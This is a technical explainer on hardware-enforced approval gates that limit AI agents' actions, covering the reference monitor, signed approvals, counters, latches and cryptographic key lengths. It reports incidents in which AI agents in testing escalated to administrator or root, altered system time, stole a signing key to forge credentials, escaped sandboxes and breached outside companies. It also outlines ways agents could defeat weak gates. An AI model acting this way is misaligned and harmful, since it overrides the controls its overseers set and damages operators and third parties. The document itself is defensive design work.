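# Hardware-protected approval for AI systems: latches, secure enclaves and the attacks that remain

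## An approval the governed software cannot write

Hardware-protected approval is a way to limit what an AI agent can do. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running code or sending data, and other software carries them out. A separate checker must permit each risky action before it takes effect, and hardware stores the record of that permission where the agent's own software cannot change it.

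The validator, or checker, is the program, device or person that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. An approval is the validator's decision to permit one action, in a form that hardware or protected code can check. The enforcement point is the component that an action must pass through to take effect, and it blocks any action that lacks a valid approval. Application software means the AI model's serving code, the agent program and its tools, all of which run without special privileges.

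Suppose an agent asks to send a 2 GB file to a server outside the company. In the simplest build, everything happens inside one program:

```
approved = validator_check(file, server)
if approved:
    send(file, server)
```

The agent names the file and the destination. The validator checks them and returns yes or no. The program stores the answer in the variable `approved`, a byte at some address in memory. The sending routine reads that byte and opens the connection if its value is 1.

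Any other code in the same program can store a 1 at the same address. The processor does not record which line of code wrote a value, so the sending routine cannot distinguish a 1 written by the validator from a 1 written by a script the agent created. The script could also call `send` directly without setting the variable.

An agent can do this without any hostile aim. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes an agent in training that had to save a post with a particular timestamp, through an interface that had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights by overwriting the operating system settings that control who has them, and changed the time. It could do this because the permission was an entry in a file it could write to. OpenAI adds that training rewarded the model in cases like this.

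Moving the validator into a separate program helps somewhat, because the operating system gives each running program its own memory, but the operating system itself can still write to all of it. Storing the approval outside the computer's memory, in a latch on the network card, protects it more. A latch is a hardware storage element that keeps its value until a defined event changes it, and only the validator's own chip drives the wire that sets this one. The card drops the outgoing file unless the latch holds a 1. The agent can still execute every store instruction the processor offers, but the latch has no address that those instructions can write to.

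Protecting the approval in hardware does not improve the validator's judgement. The validator can still approve a file it should have blocked, and the agent can still look for another way to send files out.

### The reference monitor

The usual test for such a design comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs of his own. An AI agent with a tool for running code is in much the same position. The study's proposal was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that user is allowed. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

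1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first requirement covers alteration by hand as well as by program, according to Anderson's second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972). Under the second, Anderson argued, any programs that may skip the check are part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small. For example, if the operating system can send the 2 GB file without passing the gate, the whole operating system is part of the gate. The third requirement is needed because without it nobody can know whether the first two hold.

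Anderson applied the test to a contemporary machine, the Honeywell HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register that confined a user's program to its own memory. (A register is a small storage location inside a processor or device that holds either data or settings that control the hardware.) But the operating system took over whenever the program needed input or output, and most of the operating system ran with the bounds check switched off, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism broke the third, because it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions with its supporting software. The system also failed on tamper resistance, since several teams had already broken into it.

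The Burroughs 6700, another machine in the study, had a flaw even more like the writable variable. It controlled access through descriptors, small records that specify which memory a program may use, but Anderson noted that it left some of them within reach of user programs. This made it very hard to be sure that a malicious program had not altered them.

Anderson recommended hardware checks mainly because software checks on every reference would be too slow. Speed matters less for an AI agent's approvals, since a 2 GB upload can wait a few milliseconds for a decision. Hardware is useful here because it keeps the approval out of the governed software's reach.

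The study also reports that teams of hired attackers had broken every system they had tried. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attack would have proved little, because the system's security would still have been unknown. The same caution applies to any gate trusted mainly because nobody has broken it yet.

### Three things to protect

*Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating-system security, separates the specification of who may do what from the mechanism that enforces it, and uses the name "reference monitor" only for the mechanism. An approval gate needs a further division because a validator makes a new decision about each action. The gate therefore consists of the validator, the approval state and the enforcement point. The approval state is everything in storage that the decision depends on, including the approval itself, the keys, the counters and the rules.

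An attacker needs to defeat only one of the validator, the approval state and the enforcement point. Someone who controls the validator can get genuine approvals for bad actions, which the rest of the system then carries out as designed. Someone with write access to the approval state can forge an approval or, less visibly, change the rules so that a correctly working validator approves a bad action. Someone who can bypass the enforcement point does not need approval at all.

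The enforcement point is probably the easiest of these to get wrong in a hardware design. If an engineer puts the approval in a latch that no software can set, but relies on the network driver, a piece of the operating system, to read the latch before sending anything, whoever controls the operating system can delete that check and send the file without the latch being set. To prevent this, the latch has to act on something the data must physically pass through.

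### Application, host and physical attackers

How much of this an attacker can reach depends on the attacker's level of access. Processors run code at different privilege levels, and ordinary application code runs at the lowest, which is where AI agents start. At this level, the hardware refuses any instruction that would change the memory map or take direct control of a device. An attacker can still write anywhere in its own program's memory, send requests to other programs and look for flaws in the software that responds.

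The host level means control of the operating system, the hypervisor or the boot firmware. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs with more privilege than all other programs on it and can read and write their memory. A hypervisor divides one physical computer among several virtual machines and runs beneath their kernels. Firmware is software that a manufacturer stores in a chip on the board or in a device. Boot firmware runs first when the power comes on and sets up the hardware before any operating system loads.

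A host attacker has two further abilities, direct memory access (DMA) and reset. DMA lets a device such as a disk controller read and write memory without going through the processor, so the attacker can instruct a device to overwrite a byte that the processor would have protected. A unit called an IOMMU limits which addresses each device can reach, but the kernel or hypervisor normally programs it, so the limit does little against an attacker who controls either. Reset is a signal that returns a circuit to its starting state. A host attacker can usually restart the machine, and a latch that starts up in the "approved" position would open the gate at every restart.

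An attacker with physical access to the machine can replace a chip, cut the wire between latch and gate, or fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and reads or alters the traffic. An AI agent can carry out such attacks only with a person's help. The reference monitor does not cover physical attacks well, because Anderson assumed locks, guards and working hardware. Current proposals for AI chips cannot assume these, because the owner of the machine may be the adversary. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call for protection against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states.

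For the file transfer, the levels work out as follows.

| Where the approval is | Application attacker | Host attacker | Physical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable in the agent's own program | Can write it | Can write it | Can write it |
| The memory of a separate program | Needs a flaw in that program or the operating system | Can write it | Can write it |
| A latch that only the validator's chip can set | Needs a flaw in the validator's chip | Needs a flaw in the validator's chip or the card | Can rewire or replace it |

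Enclaves, regions of a main processor's memory that aim to keep out even the operating system, fall between the table's second and third rows.

### Approvals that travel as messages

The validator is usually on another chip or in another building, rather than connected to the gate by a single wire, so its approval passes through memory and networks that the attacker may control. The gate then has to recognise a genuine approval by its content, and four cryptographic tools make that possible.

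A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, reduces the 2 GB file to 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An approval can therefore contain this hash instead of the file.

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a sender computes from a message *m* and a secret key *k*: *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*). The receiver holds the same key, recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. Without *k*, an attacker cannot produce a valid tag for a new message. But the gate needs *k* to check approvals, so anyone who extracts *k* from the gate can forge them.

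A digital signature uses two keys. The validator signs approvals with a private key, and the gate checks them with a public key that cannot produce signatures. The gate doesn't need to keep the public key secret, but nobody else can be allowed to replace it, because a gate that holds an attacker's public key will accept the attacker's approvals.

Attestation applies a signature to the machine itself. Hardware computes a hash of the code it has loaded, adds its configuration and signs the result with a key from the chip, so that a distant party can check which validator is running before trusting its decisions. (The word has a looser meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's fairness or performance as well.)

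None of these tools shows whether a message is new, so an approval from last week still has a valid signature today. They also depend on the keys staying secret. OpenAI found that in the July incident, agents obtained the signing key of an internal package server and used it to make administrator credentials with valid signatures, which the server accepted.

### Why the host level matters for AI agents

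In 2024 a designer could reasonably have assumed that only human intruders would take over the host, but that changed during 2026. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, on a task that would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

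The July incident happened on real machines, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. On July 9, according to OpenAI, two agents independently gained root access, meaning full administrative control, on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Other agents then broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production machines and gained root on at least one. On July 19, agents gained root on one of OpenAI's own underlying machines, and then administrator rights over the cluster it belonged to. They could have written an approval stored in that machine's memory, however well the operating system had separated it from their programs.

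On July 9, the second agent had root inside its virtual machine, but that was not enough to reach the internet because network controls outside the machine blocked it. The agent got out later through flaws in a package server that it had permission to use. In Anderson's terms, this gate resisted tampering but was not always invoked, because the package server provided a second path around it. One lesson OpenAI draws is that workloads must not be able to modify their own network boundaries.

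The test conditions made all this more likely. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the evaluation prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation and ran without the filters it uses in production. The agents also lacked "auto-review", a production feature in which another model examines actions that need elevated permissions before they run. Based on preliminary experiments, OpenAI reports that this software validator would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But flagged actions must also be blocked, and the experiments do not establish whether the block would have held against an agent with root access to the machine that enforced it.

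Anthropic's case is weaker evidence on this point. At the end of July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). But the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI：我们黑了不止一家公司，Anthropic：我也是* (2026) that the models had internet access by accident, after isolation failed in a programme of more than 140,000 test runs. They therefore did not have to break out of the machine they ran on before doing damage outside it, which included stealing credentials.

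The most controlled evidence came on December 1 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July break-in, failed every time.

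AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions. The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. These conditions matter a good deal for estimating how often a deployed agent would attack its host, but less for designing an approval gate, which is there for when the other safeguards have failed.

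Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given a general goal. The security firm Irregular tests models by having them attack real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

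## Tying an approval to one action

The agent cannot write to the latch on the network card, but it can still misuse an approval, because a 1 in the latch lets the card send whatever comes next.

Suppose the validator has read the 2 GB file, found nothing confidential and set the latch. If nothing clears the latch after the transfer, the agent can send the same file again, which is called a replay. It can also substitute a different transfer, either by queuing the customer database ahead of the approved file or by sending the approved file to a different server. Or it can submit a harmless file and overwrite it after the validator has read it but before the card sends it, which programmers call a "time of check to time of use" error. Clearing the latch after every transfer stops the replay, but the agent still chooses which transfer uses up the approval.

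To close these gaps, the validator sends the card a message that describes one action, and the card compares the message with the data it is about to send.

### What the approval contains

For the file transfer, the message needs six fields, 76 bytes in all.

| Field | In the file transfer | Size | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action digest *d* | A hash of the operation, the file and the destination | 32 bytes | The agent sends another file, or sends it elsewhere |
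| Enforcement point *e* | The card's serial number | 8 bytes | A second card with the same key accepts the approval too |
| Nonce *n* | A random number that the card drew for this request | 16 bytes | The agent collects approvals now and uses them later |
| Counter *c* | 42, one more than in the last approval | 8 bytes | The same approval works twice |
| Expiry *x* | 30 seconds after the decision | 8 bytes | An unused approval stays valid for years |
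| Rule version *v* | 12 | 4 bytes | An approval outlives the rules that allowed it |

The validator computes the digest as *d* = H(operation, H(file), address, port), where H is SHA-256, so a change to any of the four inputs gives a different digest. The inputs need fixed lengths or clear separators. Without them, port 2443 on server 203.0.113.1 and port 443 on server 203.0.113.12 both become `203.0.113.12443` when joined as text, so an approval for one server is also valid for the other.

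The approval should contain the numeric address that the card puts on each packet. If it contains a name such as `backup.example` instead, software on the host has to look up the address, and an attacker on the host can make the lookup return a different machine's address.

Either a nonce (a number used once) or a counter can stop a replay. A nonce works because the card stores each one it draws and deletes it after use, but the card has to send it to the validator before every decision. A counter avoids this exchange, but the card must keep the highest value it has accepted through a power cut, which takes storage of the kind found in secure microcontrollers. A design with both can survive a fault in one, such as a random number generator that starts repeating numbers.

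The rule version lets the card reject approvals issued under old rules. If the company bans transfers to that server at noon, the validator raises the version from 12 to 13, and the card refuses any unused approvals from 11:59. The message that raises the version needs authentication as well, or an attacker could set the version back to 12.

### The formula and the checks

The validator computes a tag over all six fields:

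*t* = MAC(*k*, *d* ‖ *e* ‖ *n* ‖ *c* ‖ *x* ‖ *v*)

Here *k* is the secret key that the validator shares with the card, and ‖ means that one field directly follows another. The validator sends the six fields and the tag. HMAC-SHA-256, a common MAC, gives a 32-byte tag. Designers often cut the tag to 16 bytes, which makes the whole approval 92 bytes.

The card then works through these steps and stops at the first failure:

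1. Recompute the tag from the fields it received and compare it with *t*.
2. Check that *e* is its own serial number and *v* is the current rule version.
3. Check that the time *x* has not yet passed.
4. Check that *n* is a nonce it has drawn and not yet used, and that *c* is greater than the highest counter value in its storage.
5. Copy the file and the destination into its own memory, compute the digest and compare it with *d*.
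6. Store *c* as the new highest value, delete *n*, and wait until the storage confirms both.
7. Send the copy.

The card checks the tag first because, until then, any of the other fields could be forged. It hashes the 2 GB late because hashing that much data is slow, and an attacker could otherwise keep the card busy with junk.

When the card compares two tags, it should always compare all the bytes. If it stops at the first byte that differs, a tag with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure that delay can find the correct tag one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses for a 16-byte tag.

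Step 5 defends against check-then-change. If the card hashed the file in the host's memory and then read it again to send it, the agent could alter the file between the two reads. The card has to send the same bytes it hashed, but few network cards have enough spare memory to hold a 2 GB file. A designer can instead split the file into about 30,500 pieces of 64 KB, list the hash of each piece, and put a hash of that list in the approval. The card loads the list, which takes up just under 1 MB, and checks it against the approval. It then checks each piece against the list before sending it. An attacker can still interrupt the transfer partway through but can't substitute a different piece.

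### The transfer, case by case

Suppose the highest counter value stored on the card is 41. At 14:00:00 the validator approves the transfer with counter 42 and expiry 14:00:30. Sending the file over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes 16 seconds.

| Case | What happens | What the card does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The approval arrives at 14:00:01 and everything matches | Stores 42 and sends the file |
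| Replay | The agent submits the same approval again at 14:00:20 | Refuses, because 42 is not greater than 42 and the nonce is gone |
| Swapped file | The agent submits the customer database with the approval | Refuses at the digest |
| Swapped destination | The agent keeps the file and changes the server | Refuses at the digest |
| Expired approval | The agent holds the approval back until 14:01:00 | Refuses at the expiry check |
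| Power loss | The power fails after the card has stored 42 and before it has sent anything | Refuses the approval after restarting, so the validator has to issue a new one |

The expiry check works only if the card's clock is reliable. The agent in OpenAI's report that made itself administrator did so to change the time, and the same change would make an expired approval valid again on any card that takes its time from the host. A card without a trustworthy clock can start its own timer when it generates the nonce and discard the nonce after 30 seconds.

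The power-loss case depends on the order of steps 6 and 7. Suppose a card relies on the counter alone and sends the file before storing the new count. If an attacker cuts the power just after the last byte leaves, the card restarts with 41 in storage and accepts approval 42 again. The attacker can repeat this until the approval expires. Sending the same file to the same server twice does little harm, but repeating a payment order could do much more.

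So the counter must advance before the action or together with it. If it advances first, an approval works at most once, and a power cut can use up the approval before the action happens. The two can happen together when the action is itself a write to the storage that holds the counter, because one operation can then change both or neither. This is not possible for a network transfer, because nobody can recall bytes once they are sent. In either case, the counter must be kept where an attacker cannot restore an old copy of it, which is particularly difficult for enclaves.

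### A second check at the point of effect

Many designs check the approval in one place and carry out the action in another. *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026) gives an example from a phone (DMA here is the EU's Digital Markets Act). A protected chip approves a message to alice@example.com. The operating system then changes the recipient to an attacker's address and passes the altered message to the component that sends messages. If that component does not check the recipient against the approval, the message goes to the attacker even though the protected chip worked correctly.

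Das is an independent inventor in India. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, are not standards, and carry a notice that they should be cited only as "work in progress". Das posted a second Internet-Draft, *Hardware-Rooted National Control to Prevent Covert Intelligence Data Export* (2026), a week later.

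Das calls the scheme "execution finality". In this report's terms, the validator approves one exact action, and the enforcement point independently compares the approval with the real operation just before it takes effect. The fields are much like the six above: a fingerprint of the file, the exact recipient, a 30-second window, the policy version and a fresh nonce. The second draft requires the validator to commit its evidence before it releases the approval or in the same step, and any stale, replayed or mismatched approval fails closed, so the action does not happen.

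Das also objects to bearer tokens, such as the session cookies that keep a browser logged in, because they work for whoever holds them. A thief who copies a messaging token can send thousands of messages to anyone. If an approval contains a digest of the action, a thief can use it only to carry out the action the validator already approved.

The second check is the useful idea in these drafts, though it is close to Anderson's rule that the mechanism must always be invoked. Das argues that platforms can introduce the scheme step by step without new hardware. That is true against a compromised application, but probably not against an attacker who controls the host, because that attacker can delete a second check in the operating system's own code. Das partly concedes this, saying that new hardware may be necessary where the owner needs proof that no path avoids the check.

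The example in the second draft that would be hardest to build lets an application use a phone's exact position but lets a given recipient receive only the city. A network card cannot easily check how precise a position is. The validator could have the position rounded first and then approve the hash of the rounded version, so the card would only have to compare 32-byte hashes.

### How long the tag, the counter and the keys should be

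An attacker without the key can still guess the tag. A 32-bit tag has 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible values, so trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second takes just under 50 days. If the card draws a new nonce every 30 seconds, the correct tag changes too, so a value that was wrong earlier may become correct. The attacker's chance of success over those 50 days is still about 63%.

| Tag length | All values at 1,000 guesses a second | All values at a billion guesses a second |
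|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 50 days | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 bits | 585 million years | 585 years |
| 128 bits | about 10²⁸ years | about 10²² years |

An attacker has to send every guess to the card, because nobody without the key can tell a correct tag from a wrong one. The card can therefore slow the attacker down by limiting the rate of guesses. At one guess a second, trying every 32-bit tag would take 136 years. But an attacker could then flood the card with bad tags to delay genuine approvals, so a longer tag is the better defence. For a single card that handles 1,000 messages a second, 64 bits are enough. A 128-bit tag is 8 bytes longer and leaves room for faster cards, or for an attacker with thousands of cards to try at once.

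At 1,000 approvals a second, a 32-bit counter reaches its maximum in just under 50 days. It then either stays there, and the card refuses every approval, or wraps round to zero, and old approvals can pass as new. A 64-bit counter would last 585 million years at that rate, so 128 bits would add nothing. A designer limited to 32 bits can change the key before the counter wraps, which invalidates every old approval.

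Random nonces need more bits than counters because they can repeat by chance. After 2³² draws from 64-bit values, the probability that some value has repeated is about 39%. At 1,000 draws a second, reaching that point takes 50 days. With 128-bit nonces, reaching the same probability at that rate takes 585 million years.

The digest and the key have to be longer because an attacker can work on them without going through the card. An agent usually writes the files it sends, so it could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get the first approved and send the second. Finding such a pair for a 128-bit hash takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts, or seven months at a trillion hashes a second, which a large computing cluster could manage. For SHA-256 it takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Likewise, anyone who has seen one genuine approval can test possible values of *k* on their own machines,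 so *k* needs at least 128 bits.

### Who can forge an approval

If a card and the validator share a key, either can forge an approval, and the approval doesn't show which one made it. If a company gives 100 cards the same key, anyone who extracts it from one card can approve actions on all of them. The validator can avoid this by deriving a separate key for each card from a master key *K*, as *k*ₑ = MAC(*K*, *e*), and never sharing *K*. Each card's key must still be stored where the host cannot read it.

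With signatures, only the validator can produce a valid approval. The card holds no secret that an attacker could use to forge one, though it must still protect the public key from replacement. After an incident, an auditor can use a signature to show that the approval came from the validator's key, whereas a MAC tag could have come from the card itself, since it holds the same key as the validator.

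An Ed25519 signature, a common modern type, takes 64 bytes, compared with 16 for the tag. Checking the signature also takes considerably more computation, though very little compared with hashing a 2 GB file. For a card that approves thousands of small actions a second, shared keys may be the only practical choice.

### What the 1,024-bit RSA findings affect

Older hardware often checks RSA signatures. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two large prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two results on 1,024-bit RSA keys. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), the company's AI agents found these results together with human experts, including the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé.

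In plain RSA, multiplying the signatures on two numbers gives the signature on their product, so an attacker who can get enough chosen numbers signed can forge signatures on others without finding the private key. To prevent this, standards surround the message's hash with fixed bytes, called padding, before signing. DeepMind found that in one widely used format the padding no longer makes the attack harder once the attacker controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

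The agents tested the attack on a key that another group had used in September. Forging one signature took the equivalent of 391 years on a single processor core, compared with 1,380 in September. Factoring the key would take 500,000 to a million such years. The forgery used up to 300,000 cores and finished in 3.2 days. Antipov attributes most of the gain to better code and organisation rather than a new way of breaking RSA. The agents attacked a software imitation of a signing device, whereas the September group had used a real one.

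The attack needs about 4 billion signatures on inputs of the attacker's choosing. Collecting them from a device that signs 1,000 times a second takes 46 days. The device must also accept blocks prepared by the caller, so the attack doesn't work on one that hashes the message itself. A validator is therefore exposed if it has a 1,024-bit RSA key in a separate signing device and an attacker can feed that device prepared blocks for weeks. Such an attacker could presumably get bad approvals signed directly, but forging still works after the company has cut off the attacker's access, and the forged approval never appears in the device's log.

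If the caller supplies only a 32-byte hash, such as a SHA-256 digest, forging is much harder. DeepMind estimates that its new method for this case is about 1,600 times better than the previous one, but nobody has run it at a realistic size.

The other result concerns factoring many keys. After one large preparatory computation, which takes about as much work as breaking a single key, each further 1,024-bit key would take about one-thirtieth of the work that earlier batch methods need. This too is an estimate, and nobody has yet built the algorithm. The result would matter most to a manufacturer that has put a different 1,024-bit key into each of thousands of devices.

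Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Their margin is somewhat thinner, though. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* reports that the September method lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Keys of 1,024 bits are clearly becoming easier to attack. That same month, an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number with Claude and idle graphics processors, as Ivezic (2026) describes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. US standards have long ruled out making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allow checking old ones, which is what an enforcement point does. An old card with a built-in 1,024-bit key will keep accepting approvals that match it.

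### Signatures that have to last as long as the chip

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that the rest of the chip relies on, typically a little fixed code and a public key used to check the first firmware to load. The key may stay in use for ten years or more, so its designer has to consider quantum computers, which could factor RSA keys if they became large enough. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimated number of quantum bits needed to break 2,048-bit RSA fell from tens of millions several years ago to 100,000 by February 2026, and then to 10,000.

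Quantum computers threaten shared keys much less than signatures, which need replacing. The best known quantum search would halve the effective length of a MAC key, so a 256-bit key would have an effective length of 128 bits. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order of June 2026 requires post-quantum signatures, designed to resist quantum computers, on high-value systems by 2031. They quote a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that buying equipment without such protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement". For systems that cannot change yet, the agency suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

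The main replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its signatures take between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, so each would be at least 30 times as large as the 76 bytes of approval fields. Some systems already use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

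Those results, which Anthropic published in late November, include a quantum algorithm that attacks the structured type of lattice behind ML-DSA but does not break the standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA, vastly more than older attacks need. The algorithm gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows, and ML-DSA fixes that dimension at 256. CIRG expects improvements but does not know whether they will make the standard itself easier to break.

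Ryan advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now. That is sound for a server, whose owner can install a new algorithm in an afternoon, but a chip designer has to choose years ahead. CIRG's advice suits chip designers better. It recommends using the highest security level the application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and making each scheme replaceable. A card could require both an ML-DSA signature and one built only from hash functions. The hash-based standard SLH-DSA needs at least 7,856 bytes per signature, which is tolerable for a firmware update but awkward for thousands of approvals a second.

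Newer signature schemes may have undiscovered weaknesses. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude in July to weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using.

Making a signature scheme replaceable also gives attackers a new way to attack it. Nobody can alter a public key in read-only memory, even an owner who urgently needs to. If the owner can replace the key, so can anyone who forges a replacement order. Signing the order with the old key doesn't prevent this once the old scheme is broken, because an attacker can forge that signature. The order therefore needs a second signature of a different type, and the chip must be able to check it when it leaves the factory.

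## Latches and lock bits

After the network card checks an approval message, it stores the result in a latch until the data leaves. The simplest latch is a pair of small logic circuits, each with its output wired to an input of the other. A pulse on the "set" wire turns the first circuit on and the second off. The second circuit's output then holds the first one on, so the latch still stores a 1 after the pulse ends. A pulse on the "clear" wire reverses both. The latch keeps its value as long as it has power.

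The wiring determines what can change the latch. On the card, the set wire comes only from the circuit that checks the validator's approvals. The clear wire comes from the sending circuit, the expiry timer and the reset line. The latch's output controls a switch between the card's memory and its network port. Software on the host can read a copy of the output to check whether a transfer may start, but nothing leads from that copy back to the latch.

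Many chips instead give their latches addresses on a bus, the shared wires that connect processors to memory and registers. Each register then needs rules for writes. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip design, and its *Register Tool* lists the access types a designer can choose from. Software can only read an "ro" field. Writing a 1 to a bit in an "rw1s" field sets that bit.

These types apply the same rules to every writer, so the register also needs to receive the writer's identity. In OpenTitan's *RACL*, a register access control scheme, each bus request carries the requester's role. The target allows or denies the request based on that role and logs any denial. In the example given, the requesting processor can choose among three roles. An approval latch would need the host's role fixed in the wiring, because otherwise an attacker on the host could choose the validator's role.

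### The approval latch as a state machine

A single yes-or-no latch cannot distinguish a request that is waiting from one that the validator has refused, or an unused approval from a spent one. Five states are enough for the file transfer:

```
        request          approve           start sending
 idle -----------> pending -----------> approved -----------> used
  ^                   |                    |                   |
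  |      refuse       |       expiry       |     finished      |
  +-------------------+--------------------+-------------------+

 any state --- fault ---> locked --- reset ---> idle
```

| Transition | What triggers it | Who can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle to pending | A new request | Application or host software |
| Pending to approved | An approval that passes every check | The validator |
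| Pending to idle | A refusal, or no answer in time | The validator or the card's timer |
| Approved to used | The card is about to send the first byte | The card's sending circuit |
| Approved to idle | The approval expires | The card's timer |
| Used to idle | The last byte leaves | The card's sending circuit |
| Any state to locked | Signals that contradict each other | The card's fault detector |
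| Any state to idle | Reset | The host, or a person at the machine |

While a request is pending, the card blocks writes to the registers that describe it, so the agent cannot change the destination before the validator answers. OpenTitan has similar protections in the controller that manages a chip's life cycle, from factory testing to normal use. A requester first claims a hardware mutex, a register that gives one party exclusive use of the interface. A separate bit controls whether anyone can write to the request registers. According to OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces*, every error in this controller lasts until a reset.

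The host can reset the card at any time, but a reset only returns the card to idle, so the attacker loses an approval without gaining anything. The locked state is the weak point because a reset clears it. An attacker who can cause faults could keep trying, resetting the card each time an attempt locks it. To limit this, the card can count its lockouts in permanent storage and, after ten, stay locked until the validator sends a signed release.

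### Why one bit is a poor approval

If a bit stores 0 for "refuse" and 1 for "allow", anything that flips it from 0 to 1 approves the transfer. A person at the machine can sometimes flip it with a brief drop in the supply voltage or a laser pulse, and radiation occasionally flips it by chance. Software can also flip bits in some memory chips. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a count of 1,171 flips on one graphics card.

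OpenTitan stores important yes-or-no values in several bits. Its four-bit code for true is 0110 and its code for false is 1001. Their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ, is 4. The eight-bit versions, 10010110 and 01101001, have a distance of 8. A gate should open only for the exact true code and treat the other 15 four-bit values as refusals.

If each bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, a one-bit refusal becomes an approval once in a million tries, and a four-bit refusal once in 10²⁴. The odds are worse in practice because a voltage drop tends to push neighbouring bits in the same direction. The codes therefore mix zeros and ones, so that a fault that forces all four bits to the same value produces neither code.

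The same method protects the five states. In this set, any two codes differ in four places:

| State | Code |
|---|---|
| Idle | 00001111 |
| Pending | 00110011 |
| Approved | 01010101 |
| Used | 01011010 |
| Locked | 00111100 |

A fault has to flip four particular bits to turn "pending" into "approved". If it flips one, two or three bits, the result matches none of the five codes, and the card enters the locked state.

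The card still has to reduce the code to a signal on one wire that opens the switch, and an attacker can inject a fault there. Designers duplicate such circuits to detect faults. In OpenTitan's life-cycle controller, two copies of a selecting circuit indicate whether a secret token is valid, and the transition fails with an error if their outputs differ.

### Lock bits in real chips

An approval latch opens and closes with each transfer, while a lock bit changes only once between resets. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber et al., 2019) describes a lock bit as a machine with two states. A reset opens it, software can lock it, and only another reset can open it again. A locked read-write latch blocks all access to a region of storage until the next reset, while a locked write latch blocks only changes.

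Trusted code can therefore run first after a reset, use the resources it needs, lock them, and then start software that nobody has to trust. For an approval gate, this code could load the validator's public key into the card and lock the register that holds it.

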